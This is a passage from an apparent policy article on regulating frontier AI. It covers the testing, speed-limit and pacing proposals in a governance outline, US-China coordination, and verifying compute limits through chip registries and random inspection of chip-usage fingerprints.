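| Testing and auditing | Agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and the government can block dangerous ones | Officials must make disputed judgements |
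| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders get roughly the access that employees have | Evaluators may grow close to the developer |
| Speed limit | Developers wait before using a much stronger model to improve its successors | Research has many purposes at once |
| Pacing | The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry | Nobody has agreed how to measure or limit this |

The outline is strongest on detection and penalties. A regulator could compare a developer's own assessment with the results of licensed tests and with what the embedded evaluators saw. Blocking a model would also cost a developer far more than the fines in current state laws. A company with sales of $17 billion a quarter would lose more than $500 million for each month it had to delay a model that would raise those sales by a tenth. In June, Amodei's company proposed a power to block or deter deployments. The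 November outline extends blocking to training and to use inside the company, where a model could do harm before customers used it.

Using this power would require judgements that scientists cannot yet make reliably. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary decisions. Lifland thinks disputes over blocking are unavoidable because people know so little about measuring these risks, but he would still prefer that the government decide rather than the companies. OpenAI's rival proposal leaves a similar gap, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

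The speed limit is hard to check. During the wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, a developer could use its new model for safety research or fixing software, and the same work might also speed up the next model. Embedded evaluators could read the logs, but they would have to guess what each task was for. Lifland sees more promise in capping the computing power that companies use for AI research than in blocking models that reach certain levels of capability. A cap would be easier to check because inspectors can measure computing power.

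The last principle is the least developed. Less than two weeks before Amodei's essay appeared, Leicht complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that nobody knew what pacing meant or how to implement it. He warned that without workable mechanisms, policymakers would rush to adopt a flawed one.

The outline covers severe risks from frontier models, so it would not require a shopping agent to ask before it pays. Amodei wants states to remain free to go further in most areas, so they could add that rule. The law also would not apply to a developer abroad that sold nothing to Americans. In a passage Stanton quotes, Amodei warned that a single company's defection could endanger everyone, and that company could be Chinese.

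### What an agreement with China would need

For now, Amodei would rely mainly on measures that don't need China's consent. Stanton lists export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, blocks on China's remote use of data centres, better protection of American models, and action against training on those models' answers. Mowshowitz says Amodei supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. Such measures may slow Chinese developers but do not require them to take any precautions.

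Amodei has also called for coordination with China on safety. In a note to his November essay, he welcomed American steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline could stop an accident from turning into a crisis. But each government decides what to report, so neither can use the hotline to check whether the other is keeping to a limit.

An agreement would need more checking for some rules than for others. American officials could verify an approval rule for Chinese shopping agents by buying and testing the agents. A limit on training would be much harder to verify, because training happens inside data centres that foreigners cannot normally enter.

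Counting chips is the most practical starting point. Trager and colleagues recommend exploring a registry of who owns specialised AI chips, with a unique number for each. They also cite a 2023 proposal by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit for checking how the chips have been used. Under his scheme, each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model it is training. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, and the developer must produce training records that match the fingerprints.

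Inspectors can detect misuse of registered chips by examining a small random sample. If a country secretly uses 1% of its registered chips for a forbidden training run, inspectors who examine 300 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one misused chip, whether the country has 100,000 chips or ten million. But sampling cannot reveal unregistered chips. Inspectors would have to look for those using factory sales, electricity use and satellite images, and they would need the right to visit suspicious buildings.

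Export controls could make it easier or harder to count the advanced chips in China. They limit the number of chips there, which leaves fewer to count, but they also encourage smuggling and the production of Chinese chips, which American records do not cover. A government that expected the United States to use a chip registry to tighten export controls would have little reason to fill it in honestly.

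The plan to leave inspection to national regulators works among allies, but the United States and China would not trust each other's regulators. Foreign inspectors would have to verify the training records without taking the model or the methods used to build it, because both countries would also fear spying. Trager and colleagues leave out military laboratories because they expect progress on arms control to be slower, but a limit on civilian training would achieve little if an army could continue the same work on its own chips.

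Rivals may be unable to verify each other's compliance with some rules. A waiting period, for example, governs how a company uses its own model internally, and even an evaluator working there would struggle to check it. A limit on the total computing power used in each training run is cruder, but inspectors could check it without observing the company's daily work.

An agreement would have to reveal a serious violation early enough for the other country to respond, most likely by resuming its own development, but it would not have to catch every violation. If a secret training run takes six months to produce a decisive advantage, inspections could deter it if they would find it after two months, but not if they would find it after a year.
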